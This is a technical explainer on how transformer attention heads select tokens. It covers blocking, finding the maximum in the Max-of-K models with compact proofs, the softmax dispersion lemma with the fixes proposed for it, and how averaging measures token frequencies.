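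Skip-trigrams can solve this task if their rules may depend on position, though Adhikari took it as known that they can't. The rules raise the logits of the first two names and lower the logit of the third, so the name that appears once ends up with a higher logit than the repeated one. The trained heads do something similar. One spreads its attention over the first two names and copies them, while the other gives about half its attention to the third name and mostly lowers the logit of the wrong answer. A single head couldn't promote a name in one position and demote it in another, because attention weights are positive and the OV circuit is the same for every source token.

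Without positional information, skip-trigrams do fail, because each appearance of a name would add the same amount to its logit. That amount would have to be positive for a name that appeared once to beat names that never appeared, but then a name that appeared twice would beat both. Adhikari also trained a two-head model without positional information. That model might have needed competition between source tokens, but it reached only about 70% accuracy and so didn't solve the task. The model that did solve the task didn't need such competition.

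### Reading absence from the order of preference

Blocking also lets a head signal that a token is absent from the text. If a head always attends to token 2 when that token is present, then its attention to token 3 implies that token 2 is absent. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* (Greenspan and Wynroe, 2023) describes a trained model that uses blocking this way. The model has one attention layer with two five-dimensional heads, and no MLPs or layer normalization.

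The task's inputs are sequences of whole numbers from 0 to 11. Some are noise. The rest end in 0 and contain two signal tokens from 1 to 4, which may be the same. Each of the ten possible pairs has its own arbitrary answer, regardless of order. For example, a sequence with 1 and 4 should continue with 3, and one with two 3s should continue with 7. Greenspan and Wynroe called the task "OV-coherent" because the destination token is always 0. In Anthropic's task, by contrast, the same source token had to have different effects at different destinations.

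The model reached perfect accuracy. Each head learned a strict order of preference among the signal tokens and gave nearly all its attention to the highest one present. The first head preferred 2, then 3, then 4, then 1, and the second had the reverse order. If the two signal tokens differ, the heads therefore always attend to different ones. Each head then raises the logits of the pairs that are still possible:

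| Token attended to | Pairs the first head promotes | Pairs the second head promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1+1 | 1+1, 1+2, 1+3, 1+4 |
| 2 | 1+2, 2+2, 2+3, 2+4 | 2+2 |
| 3 | 1+3, 3+3, 3+4 | 2+3, 3+3 |
| 4 | 1+4, 4+4 | 2+4, 3+4, 4+4 |

If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3 and promotes 1+3, 3+3 and 3+4. It leaves out 2+3 because it would have attended to 2 if the text contained 2. The second head attends to 4 and promotes 2+4, 3+4 and 4+4. 3+4 is the only pair that both heads promote. The same check works for all ten pairs. The trained weights are less even than this table, but they follow the same pattern.

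The OV circuit here depends on the blocking in the QK circuit. A frozen attention pattern on this text would show that the first head attends to 3 and promotes three pairs, but not why it leaves out 2+3. The head leaves out that pair because 2 would have had a high score if it had been in the text.

However, unlike exclusive-or, the task doesn't need blocking, because adding fixed contributions from each token is enough to solve it. One head could attend equally to the two signal tokens and let each add 2 to every mixed pair that contains it and 3 to its own double. For a text with 3 and 4, the pair 3+4 gets an average of 2, the doubles 3+3 and 4+4 get 1.5, and every other pair gets 1 or less. For a text with two 3s, 3+3 gets 3 and no other pair gets more than 2. Greenspan and Wynroe found that a single head could solve the task if it had at least four dimensions. Their two-head models still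 preferred the reversed orders in most training runs with three or more dimensions per head. With fewer dimensions, some models split their attention in ways that were harder to interpret, and even heads with one dimension reached perfect accuracy.

The simple solution also counts against the word "superposition" in the title. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has components or dimensions, so the features must overlap. For example, a toy model in Anthropic's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, had to fit five attentional features into two heads. Greenspan and Wynroe's heads share a job that one head could do alone, so a lack of capacity doesn't force them to share it. One of the two researchers later agreed that interference between heads isn't enough to count as superposition, but still found the reversed preferences interesting. Anthropic's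 researchers had become similarly unsure about the label for their own two-head model once they understood its algorithm.

Larger models may well spread single features over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues compared two versions of their replacement for an attention layer. Each component could combine the attention patterns of several heads in one version, but had to use just one head in the other. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active components to reach the same accuracy, which the researchers treated as moderate evidence for attention superposition. But both versions took their attention patterns from the original model, so the experiment couldn't show whether that model's heads were blocking anything.

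## Finding the largest item with sharp attention

The attention heads Greenspan and Wynroe studied attended to whichever signal token ranked highest. If a head ranks tokens by numerical size and its OV circuit copies the attended token, the head returns the largest number in the text.

### From scores to a maximum

Suppose source token $j$ carries the number $z_j$. The head gives it a score of $\beta z_j$, where $\beta$ is positive, and copies the number itself. The head's output is then

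$$\frac{\sum_j z_j\, e^{\beta z_j}}{\sum_j e^{\beta z_j}}$$

For the numbers 3, 7 and 4 with $\beta = 1$, the 7 gets a weight of 0.94 and the output is 6.79. With $\beta = 2$, the weight is 0.997 and the output is 6.99. A weighted average that puts almost all its weight on the highest-scoring item is a soft argmax. The output stays slightly below the true maximum because the smaller numbers always keep some weight, but it approaches the maximum as $\beta$ grows.

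A number that is $d$ below the maximum lowers the output by at most $d\,e^{-\beta d}$, which is never more than $0.37/\beta$. Numbers far below the maximum have little effect on the output because their weight shrinks exponentially, faster than $d$ grows.

Theorists often simplify the problem with hard attention, which replaces the softmax with a rule that gives all the weight to the highest score. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, writes out the matrices of a hard-attention head that returns the maximum exactly. Each token's vector is $(z, 0, 1)$, and

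$$W_Q = (0 \;\; 0 \;\; 1), \qquad W_K = W_V = (1 \;\; 0 \;\; 0)$$

The query is therefore 1 at every position, and each token's key and value are both $z$. The score is $1 \times z = z$, so the same number determines where the head attends and what it copies.

The maximum is the largest value in a list, and the argmax is the position that holds it. In 3, 7, 4, 7 the maximum is 7 and the argmax is positions 2 and 4. A hard-attention head needs a rule for such ties. Bollig describes one rule that picks the leftmost maximum, with weights of 0, 1, 0, 0, and another that divides the attention equally between the tied positions, with weights of 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5. Both return 7. The softmax always gives equal scores equal weights, so it behaves like the second rule. The tie also brings the softmax's output closer to 7, because two 7s leave less weight for the 3 and the 4. With $\beta = 1$, the output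 is 6.79 with one 7 and 6.89 with two.

Ties do cause errors if the OV circuit copies positions instead of numbers. Splitting attention equally between positions 2 and 4 gives an average of 3, but position 3 holds a 4, which isn't the largest number.

Bollig's transformer for finding the argmax avoids this with an extra step. The head writes the maximum at every position, next to that position's own number, and a small feed-forward network then checks whether the two are equal. This works for any number of ties, but an exact comparison needs hard attention. An ordinary softmax head with $\beta = 1$ would write 6.89, which doesn't match any of the four numbers.

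### The Max-of-K model

Heads can learn the same method in training. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a task they call Max-of-K, in which the model reads K whole numbers and outputs the largest. In the main experiment, the model reads four numbers from 0 to 63. It has one layer with one attention head, 32 dimensions and no MLP. At the last position it produces a logit for each of the 64 possible answers and predicts the one with the highest logit.

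They trained 151 models from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences. This is less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences, so the models couldn't simply have memorised the answers. The models' average accuracy over all possible sequences was 0.9992.

The QK circuit gives a table of scores with a row for each possible last number, which supplies the query, and a column for each possible source number. The researchers used a singular value decomposition to write this table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is the product of a list of numbers for the rows, a list for the columns, and a singular value that gives the pattern's strength. The strongest pattern had a singular value of about 7,800 and the next about 13, so the table is approximately rank one, meaning that one pattern describes almost all of it.

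The list for the rows was almost constant, so the last number hardly affects how the head scores the others. The list for the columns rose steadily with the source number. All 4,096 scores therefore roughly follow the rule that each increase of one in a source number raises its score by about 1.236. Since $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$, a source token with 40 gets 3.44 times the weight of one with 39, and nearly 12 times the weight of one with 38. The rows weren't identical, and in the model the researchers examined most closely, some last numbers made the head a little more selective than others.

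The OV circuit copies the number the head attends to. In its 64-by-64 table, a number raises its own logit by about 21.7 more than it raises another number's logit on average. Copying is less reliable for numbers up to about 6, where some other logit can get a larger boost. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

The head barely uses a token's position to find the largest number. Gross and colleagues separated the part of each score that depends on a token's position from the part that depends on its number. The positional part averaged about 0.31, much less than the effect of increasing a number by one. When they set it to zero, the average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

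The head compares the numbers entirely in the scores and the softmax, so freezing the attention pattern removes the comparison. If we freeze the attention weights computed for the list 12, 40, 39, 5 and then change the 12 to 60, the frozen head still outputs 40, while the unfrozen head outputs 60.

### Why 53% of the attention can be enough

With a ratio of only 3.44 between neighbouring numbers, the attention is often far from all or nothing. Suppose the largest number is 40, one rival is 39 and the other two are much smaller. The weight on 40 is

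$$\frac{3.44}{3.44 + 1} \approx 0.77$$

If all three rivals are 39, it falls to $3.44/(3.44+3)$, or 0.53.

The answer can still be right because the head doesn't write the average of the numbers as a single quantity. Each number mainly raises its own logit, so the attention weights act like votes, and the model picks the number with the most. If every row of the OV table had the average lead of 21.7, the logit of 40 would exceed that of 39 by about

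$$21.7 \times (w_{40} - w_{39})$$

where $w_{40}$ and $w_{39}$ are the total weights on all copies of each number.

| The three rivals of 40 | Weight on 40 | Lead of 40's logit over 39's |
|---|---|---|
| One 39, two much smaller | 0.77 | 11.9 |
| 39, 38 and 37 | 0.71 | 11.0 |
| Two 39s, one much smaller | 0.63 | 5.7 |
| Three 39s | 0.53 | 1.5 |

The head has little sharpness to spare. One 40 gets 3.44 times the weight of one 39, so it outweighs three 39s together but would not outweigh four. A list of four numbers has room for only three 39s beside the 40. A longer list could hold more, while the step in the scores would stay the same. A repeated maximum makes the task easier because the weights of all its copies count toward the same answer.

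The lead of 1.5 is a rough estimate from average values, and other parts of the model could change it. For example, the last number also affects the logits without passing through the head. These effects average about 2.5 in size, although in the closely examined model they mostly favour larger numbers, which would help here.

The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the models get this hardest case right. Only 252 of the 16.8 million sequences consist of a number and three copies of the number just below it. The average model gets about 13,000 sequences wrong, so it could fail on all 252 without noticeably lowering its accuracy.

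### Proving that the head works

Gross and colleagues used these models to study whether knowing a model's mechanism reduces the computation needed to prove how well the model performs. Each proof gives a lower bound on accuracy over all possible sequences. The models' actual accuracy averages 0.9992, so a bound below that means the proof fails to verify some sequences that the models get right.

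| Proof | Cases it works through | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every sequence | 0.9992 | About 140 trillion |
| Cubic | The maximum, the last number and one other number | 0.953 | About 34 million |
| Subcubic | Two of these at a time | 0.702 | About 2 million |

The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence. It requires no understanding of the model and loses no accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by more than 64.

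The cubic proof, whose cost grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, uses a property of the shared denominator. Choose a wrong answer, and let $d_j$ be how much source token $j$ would favour it over the right answer if that token had all the attention. The head as a whole then favours the wrong answer by

$$D = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} d_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{which rearranges to} \qquad \sum_j e^{s_j}(d_j - D) = 0$$

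In the rearranged form, each source token has its own term. If the list contains two different rivals, we can replace the one with the smaller term by a copy of the other. The sum remains at least zero, so the new list favours the wrong answer by at least $D$. Ignoring position, the worst list for a given maximum and last number therefore always repeats a single rival. The proof needs to check only lists of this kind, and if the model is right on the relevant ones, it is also right on all their mixtures.

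This makes the proof much shorter but also too pessimistic. The model easily gets the list 3, 39, 10, 40 right, with an estimated lead of 11.9 over 39. But the proof checks each rival without using the values of the others, so it accepts this list only if the model is also right on 39, 39, 39, 40, where the estimated lead is only 1.5. The proof then subtracts allowances for the worst possible effects of position. If the remaining lead isn't positive, the proof can't accept any list that ends in its only 40 and contains a 39, even though the model may get nearly all of those lists right.

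A still simpler argument would treat the head's output as a weighted average and assume the worst possible weights. Gross and colleagues point out that this guarantees an accuracy of only 0%, since a head that gave no attention to the largest number would be wrong. A useful bound has to account for how much attention each smaller number can receive. A smaller number can do harm through its copied value or by taking attention away from the maximum, so the one with the most damaging copied value isn't always the most harmful.

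The subcubic proofs save more work by not checking every combination of the maximum, the last number and a rival. They group all rivals that are at least a chosen gap below the maximum and assume the worst about what the OV circuit could write for any of them. If a rival is closer than that gap, the proof counts the model as wrong.

Close rivals are common enough that excluding them from a proof noticeably lowers the accuracy it can establish. About 6% of all sequences contain a number exactly one below the maximum, so a proof that excludes them can establish an accuracy of at most 0.94. Excluding every sequence with a rival within five of the maximum lowers that limit to 0.72. The actual proofs also lose accuracy in other ways.

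Another loss comes from adding up the separate worst cases for each part of the model, even if no single list could produce them all. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by splitting some terms into an average and a remainder. They kept the average together with the other terms that depend on the same number, and assumed the worst case only for the remainder. Without this step, the subcubic bound fell from 0.702 to 0.349.

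The near-rank-one structure of the scores also helped. Replacing the score table with a rank-one table and bounding the error gave a bound of 0.675, slightly below the 0.702 of the subcubic proof. But when the researchers simplified each matrix behind the table separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the bound useless. Although the actual error in the table was tiny, they had no short argument for why the errors didn't build up.

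The shorter proofs are more valuable for longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained separate models on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, with estimated accuracies of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.995. The cubic proof guaranteed accuracies of at least 0.941, 0.914 and 0.884 in under two minutes. Brute force on lists of 20 would take about $2^{148}$ operations, far more than any computer could perform. These are toy models from 2024, and the researchers left open whether the method could work on larger ones.

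### A maximum over only some tokens

The Max-of-K head compares every number it can read. A head can also find the largest number among only those source tokens that meet a condition. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, gave a construction for this as part of RASP-L, a small programming language whose programs translate into transformer weights. If the numbers run from 1 to $N$, the head gives source token $j$ the score

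$$s_j = z_j + 2N c_j$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the token meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. Every qualifying token scores at least $2N + 1$ and every other token at most $N$, so the highest score always belongs to the largest qualifying number.

Suppose $N$ is 10, the destination token is 8, and the condition is that a source token must be smaller than the destination token:

| Source token | Smaller than 8? | Score | Weight |
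|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 23 | 0.02 |
| 9 | No | 9 | 0.00000001 |
| 7 | Yes | 27 | 0.94 |
| 4 | Yes | 24 | 0.05 |
| 8 | No | 8 | 0.000000005 |

The 9 is the largest number in the list, but it gets almost no weight because it lacks the bonus of 20. The qualifying tokens all get the same bonus, so it doesn't change their weights relative to each other. An ordinary softmax would still give a qualifying 6 more than a third as much weight as the 7. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume a temperature of zero, which a real head can approximate by enlarging its scores.

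A single head can add the two parts of the score because the sum of two dot products is a dot product of longer vectors. One dimension of the query and key is used for $z_j$, as in Bollig's head. For the condition, other dimensions of the query mark which of the $N$ possible numbers the destination token is, and the same dimensions of the key mark the numbers for which the source token qualifies. The dot product of these parts is $c_j$. This general method takes $N$ more dimensions, though some conditions may need fewer.

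A condition that depends on the destination token also requires a different kind of score table from the one in the Max-of-K models. In those models, all rows were nearly the same because the last number didn't affect which numbers the head attended to most. Here, the rows must differ by more than a constant, so that the same source token can have the highest score for one destination but not for another.

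When no source token qualifies, RASP-L programs return a default value, but the formula alone gives every token a bonus of zero, so the head returns the largest number among all of them. This output looks like any other maximum, so later layers couldn't use it to detect that the condition had failed. The model would need a separate signal, or another token that gets the highest score whenever no source token qualifies.

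The head can find a minimum by using $-z_j$ instead of $z_j$ in the score, without changing the bonus or the OV circuit. Zhou and colleagues' program sorts a list by doing this repeatedly, each time taking the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. They claim only that weights for these operations exist, not that trained transformers learn similar weights.

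## Why sharp selection weakens as the input grows

In the Max-of-K head, each number gets about 3.44 times the weight of the number one below it. Four 39s together therefore outweigh a single 40, which gets a weight of only 0.46. The 40's weight falls to 0.26 against ten 39s and 0.03 against a hundred.

A source token outweighs $n$ other tokens combined, when those tokens all have the same score, only if its score exceeds theirs by more than $\log n$. The 40's score is higher by 1.236, which is less than $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so four such tokens together outweigh it.

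A longer list does little harm if its numbers are all different. If the list is 40, 39, 38, 37 and so on, the weights shrink geometrically, and 40 keeps at least $1 - 1/3.44$, or 0.71, of the attention. Its share falls further only when the list has many numbers just below 40. But a model has a fixed vocabulary, so a long enough text has to repeat tokens.

### The dispersion lemma

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that no choice of scores avoids this problem as long as the scores stay within fixed limits. Suppose all $n$ scores lie between $m$ and $M$, a range of width $d = M - m$, and the temperature is $T$. The numerator of any weight is at most $e^{M/T}$. The shared denominator has $n$ terms, each at least $e^{m/T}$. Therefore

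$$w_i \le \frac{e^{M/T}}{n\, e^{m/T}} = \frac{e^{d/T}}{n}$$

Swapping $m$ and $M$ in the same argument shows that every weight is at least $e^{-d/T}/n$. With $d$ and $T$ fixed, every weight therefore stays within a constant factor of $1/n$ and shrinks towards zero as the input grows, an effect called dispersion.

The bound is close to the best that a head can do. A source token gets the most attention when it has the highest possible score and all its rivals have the lowest, which gives it a weight of

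$$\frac{e^{d/T}}{e^{d/T} + n - 1}$$

For long inputs, this best-case weight is only slightly below the lemma's limit. At $T = 1$, keeping it constant while the input becomes ten times longer requires widening the range by log 10, or about 2.3.

### From one head to a whole transformer

In a real model, the scores depend on the residual stream, which depends on the text, so a longer text might widen the range of scores enough to offset its length. Veličković and colleagues tracked the size of the vectors through the layers and proved that a wider range can't offset the length indefinitely.

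A finite vocabulary has finitely many embeddings, so they all fit inside a closed and bounded region. The MLP layers are continuous functions, so they map any such region to another one. An attention layer outputs weighted averages, which stay within the region its inputs span, however many inputs there are. The softmax's normalization matters here because a plain sum could grow with the length of the text. After any fixed number of layers, the queries and keys are still bounded, so their dot products have a maximum and minimum that don't depend on the text's length.

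The lemma then applies to every head that reads the whole text. For any small $\varepsilon$, all the head's weights fall below $\varepsilon$ once $n$ exceeds $e^{d/T}/\varepsilon$.

The theorem also assumes that the head is global and that the temperature stays above zero and does not fall as the text grows. A head that can read only the last 512 tokens divides its weight among at most 512 tokens, however long the text is. Position encoding also affects whether the scores stay bounded. Rotary position encoding, which many language models use, rotates queries and keys without lengthening them, so the scores stay bounded. A penalty that keeps growing with distance would remove the lower limit on the scores, and nearby tokens could then keep their weight in a text of any length.

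Small weights lead to wrong answers if they no longer affect the rest of the model's computation. Consider a one-head model that reads a single 40 among $n - 1$ copies of 39. As $n$ grows, the head's output approaches its output for a text that contains only 39s. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so at some length the two outputs become identical, and the model gives both texts the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. For deep transformers, Veličković and colleagues only sketch the argument. The residual stream at the 40's position still holds the 40, but the later heads have also dispersed and can't bring it to the position where the model answers.

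### Evidence from a toy model and from Gemma

Veličković and colleagues studied dispersion by training a model with a single attention head between MLPs. Each input item has a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels, and the model must output the label of the item with the highest priority. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items, then tested it on larger ones. Averaged over ten random seeds, its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, where guessing would give 10%. The attention weights were sharp at the training sizes and spread out as the sets grew.

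Crowding probably contributes to this decline along with dispersion. The priorities always fill the same interval, so they lie closer together in larger sets. The highest priority exceeds the second highest by about 0.06 on average with 16 items, but by only 0.001 with 1,024. A head with slightly inaccurate scores will therefore give the highest score to the wrong item more often in larger sets, and sharper attention can't correct that.

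Veličković and colleagues also measured score ranges in Gemma 2B, a 2024 language model, while it read a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The ranges averaged 5.69 across heads. By the best-case formula, a head with that range can give one source token at most about 7% of its attention over 4,000 tokens, and only if all the other tokens have the lowest score. The widest range was 14.78, which allows up to 99.8%.

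The limit varies a lot between heads because it grows exponentially with the range. A head one standard deviation above the average, with a range of 7.74, could give one token 36% of its attention. Giving it 90% would take a range of about 10.5. So most of these heads couldn't have singled out one token in the whole file, but some could have.

Since layer normalization usually fixes the size of the vectors, training could widen the ranges only by enlarging $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Veličković and colleagues suggest two reasons why trained models don't develop very wide ranges. Noisy training data discourages extreme weights, and once attention is sharp on the training texts, almost no gradient remains to lower the rivals' scores.

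### Adjusting the temperature to the input

Lowering the temperature widens every score gap without retraining. At $T = 0$, all the attention goes to the item with the highest score, and dispersion disappears. But this makes a trained model less accurate, because that item isn't always the right one.

Suppose the right item scores 2.9, one wrong item scores 3.0 and twenty others score 0:

| Temperature | Weight of the right item |
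|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 |

Some sharpening helps because it takes attention away from the twenty other items, but too much gives all the attention to the wrong item. At intermediate temperatures, the right item still contributes enough that later layers may recover the answer.

Training a model at zero temperature from the start is difficult too. Small changes in the scores usually don't change which one is highest, so there is no gradient to learn from. At low temperatures above zero, the softmax can instead be too sensitive to its scores. Mudarisov and colleagues show that this sensitivity can grow in proportion to $1/T$, so when two scores are nearly equal, a tiny change can move most of the attention from one token to the other and make training unstable.

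Veličković and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive temperature, which depends on how spread out the attention already is. The head first computes its weights at $T = 1$ and measures their entropy. If the entropy is at most 0.5, the weights stay as they are. Otherwise, a fitted formula gives a new temperature, never above 1, and the head applies the softmax again at that temperature. An entropy of 3, equivalent to an even spread over about 20 tokens, gives a temperature of about 0.44.

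To fit the formula, the researchers used only inputs on which the right item did not have the highest score, because the best temperature for the others is zero. For each input they kept, they searched for the temperature that gave the right item the most weight, then fitted a polynomial that predicts the inverse of this temperature from the entropy.

| Number of items | Accuracy at $T = 1$ | Accuracy with adaptive temperature |
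|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The largest gain was 3.9 percentage points, at 1,024 items. The gains are statistically significant at all sizes from 64 up, but they make up little of what the model lost. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and acknowledge that their theorem still applies to it. The fitted temperature never gets much below 0.4, and a temperature of 0.4 has the same effect as widening the score range two and a half times.

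The method did better when the model could adapt to it. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B, with the adaptive softmax in every head, on thirty textbook algorithms written out as text, and this model beat an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma on nearly all of them. Applying the adaptive softmax only after training didn't work. Numbers in these tasks often take up several tokens, so a head that concentrates on a single token misses part of the number.

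### Two learned ways to sort a list

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* that models can also cope with longer inputs by limiting which tokens compete for attention. They trained small transformers to read 16 different whole numbers and write them in increasing order. The models have two layers with one attention head each, and no positional encoding. At each step, the model has to find the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote.

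Models that differed only in their random initial weights learned two kinds of solution. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly (they called these single-stage) and others failed almost completely (two-stage). With that layer in place, both kinds sorted lists of 16 almost without error, but only the two-stage models stayed accurate on longer lists.

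The relative size of the initial weights in the two layers determines which solution appears. With numbers from 1 to 128 and equal scales of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger initial weights learns faster, so a large first layer may solve the task before the second becomes involved.

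Longer lists are harder because the numbers lie closer together. With 16 random numbers from 1 to 256, neighbours in the sorted list are about 15 apart on average. If the list contains all 256 numbers, every gap is 1. Single-stage models have trouble with runs of consecutive numbers. Such runs almost never occur in short random lists, so this weakness hardly affects training accuracy.

In the two-stage models, the first layer handles many of the small gaps, and the second takes over as the gaps grow. For gaps in between, Gatmiry and colleagues argue that the first layer gives the second a hint, which is a number somewhat above the current one. The first head attends to this number, and an MLP passes the information into the second head's query. The second head then gives high scores mainly to numbers between the current number and the hint. Numbers outside this window add little to the shared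 denominator, so the second head has fewer high-scoring numbers to separate.

To test this, the researchers set the current number to 250 and forced the first head to attend to various larger numbers. The second head usually attended most to a number between 250 and the forced number. That number rose with the forced number but levelled off at about 300. At average gap sizes, the first head attends to the correct next number about 86% of the time and the second about 99.5%.

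The researchers also counted the source tokens that received a weight above 0.04. At the training length, each head in a two-stage model had about 1.5 such tokens, compared with 3.6 for the first head of a single-stage model. At eight times the training length, the first head had 3.1 in the two-stage model and 8.7 in the single-stage model.

This is consistent with the dispersion theorem because every number in these lists is different, so a list can never be longer than the vocabulary and never contains the endless repeats that force dispersion. The second stage isn't essential. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, single-stage models also handled long lists, and so did models with only one layer. The failure they studied occurs when a single head has to do the whole search.

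When the task was to find the minimum of a list whose numbers could repeat, the result was reversed, and the single-stage models did better on longer lists. The two-stage models did better on some lists with duplicates, but they failed when many values were close to the minimum, and longer random lists contain more such values. Gatmiry and colleagues think duplicates are hard because, when the next number appears $n$ times, the minimum's score must exceed that number's score by more than $\log n$. A second attention layer can therefore help or hurt on longer inputs, depending on which of the model's weaknesses they expose.

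### How long an input has to be

The lemma itself sets a generous limit for heads with wide score ranges. The table shows the length at which even the best-placed source token would drop to half the attention, assuming that the range stays as measured:

| Head | Score range | Length at which the best possible weight is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average head in Gemma 2B | 5.69 | About 300 tokens |
| Widest in Gemma 2B | 14.78 | About 2.6 million tokens |
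| Widest in Gemma 7B (2024) | 32.74 | About 170 trillion tokens |

For the widest heads, the theorem has little bearing on any text that people are likely to give a model. But the table covers only the case where every token except the top-scoring one has the lowest possible score, and in real text the other tokens' scores are often much closer to the top score.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, showed how to account for this. For each gap $t$, they count the tokens whose scores are within $t$ of the highest, including the winner itself. If this count is $N(t)$, the factor by which the scores must grow to separate the winner from its rivals is roughly the largest value of

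$$\frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

Suppose 100 rivals have scores 2 below the winner's and another 10,000 have scores 8 below. The ratio is log 101 / 2, or 2.31, for the nearer group and log 10,101 / 8, or 1.15, for both groups together, so the 100 close rivals matter more than the 10,000 distant ones. Without rescaling, the winner gets 6% of the attention. Multiplying all the scores by 2.31 raises its share to 50%.

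One experiment suggests that crowding and dispersion both weaken selection well before the input is long enough for the theorem to guarantee it. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 256 documents at a time, to find the document in its context that answers a query. On a set of search queries, it picked the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents, but only 0.2% of the time from 10,000, or about a million tokens. In one middle layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the overall size of the output barely changed. Individual heads also became less reliable, but they still gave the right document the highest score more often than the model named it.

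The researchers then multiplied the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, and restricted some layers to a selection of documents. These changes raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 20.0%. A conventional retriever built on the same base model, which compares one vector per document with the query and picks the best match, reached 20.2%. It doesn't divide attention between documents, so its low score suggests that most of the remaining errors come from ranking very similar documents, which sharper attention wouldn't fix.

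### What the alternatives give up

The lemma doesn't apply if the scores are multiplied by $\log n$, because this is equivalent to lowering the temperature as the input grows. A token whose score was $g$ below the top token's before scaling then gets $n^{-g}$ times the top token's weight, so $n$ such tokens together get $n^{1-g}$ times its weight. If $g$ is above 1, this multiple shrinks as the input grows.

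The best scaling factor depends on the model. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* that $\log n$ is the critical factor in a simplified model. All the tokens collapse towards the same direction if the factor is much smaller, and each token attends only to itself if it is much larger. But when Hayase and Karakida varied the scaling in Qwen-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, on texts longer than its training window, the model predicted text best with a factor that grew roughly as $(\log n)^2$ or slightly faster.

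Logarithmic scaling can also make attention too sharp. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) considers arithmetic that rounds every number below $2^{-p}$ to zero. If the highest score exceeds every other score by at least $\gamma$, all the other tokens get zero weight once the text has $2^{p/\gamma}$ tokens. With $p = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, this happens at 1,024 tokens. The head then uses hard attention, so it attends only to the highest-scoring token even when that is the wrong one.

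Sparse attention gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero but can still divide attention among several tokens. Sparsemax, one of the functions described in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. It chooses the threshold so that the weights sum to one. If the highest score leads every other score by $g$, where $g$ is less than 1, its token gets a weight of at least $g$ however many other tokens there are. If the weight were less than $g$, every other score would be below the threshold, and the top token would have a weight of 1 instead. With a lead of 1 or more, the top token gets all the attention, so the 40 in the opening example, which leads by 1.236, would keep all of it against any number of 39s.

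A hard cutoff gives no training feedback to tokens below it, so a head that wrongly ignores a token may go on ignoring it. The top-scoring token also needs a clear lead, which it can lose when many tokens have similar scores. In tests on sorting, reversing and recall, *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) found that sparsemax and related functions worked well on longer inputs. Giving equal weight to a fixed number of top-scoring tokens did not generalize to longer inputs on any of the tasks.

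Some forms of linear attention omit the division, so new tokens don't reduce an old token's weight. But the other tokens' contributions still add up. If the weights are positive, dividing them all by the same total doesn't change any token's share, so if the other tokens together outweigh the right token after division, they also outweigh it before.

Removing the division can also make a head less reliable at distances it hasn't seen in training. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) tested this on a one-head model that had to copy the token a fixed distance back. With raw scores divided only by the text's length, the larger versions learned the distances that occurred in training but failed on longer texts, which contained new distances. Training hadn't constrained the scores at those distances, and each score directly affected the output. With the softmax,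 the target kept its weight because its score exceeded the other tokens' scores by a margin that didn't depend on the text's length.

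## How averaging measures frequencies

Dispersion is a problem for a head that has to single out one token, but not for a head that measures how common something is. If all scores are equal and half the tokens in a text share a property, those tokens together receive half the attention, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand.

### Equal scores give a fraction

When all $n$ source tokens have the same score, each gets a weight of $1/n$, and the head outputs the plain average of their values. Setting $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to zero is enough, because every score is then zero. Suppose one coordinate of the value, $b_j$, is 1 for tokens with some property and 0 for all others. The same coordinate of the output is

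$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j b_j = \frac{\text{number of tokens with the property}}{n}$$

For the text 1 0 1 1 0 and the property "this token is a 1", the average at the last position is 3/5, or 0.6. In a model that reads from left to right, each position averages over the tokens up to and including its own, so the head outputs the running fractions 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.6.

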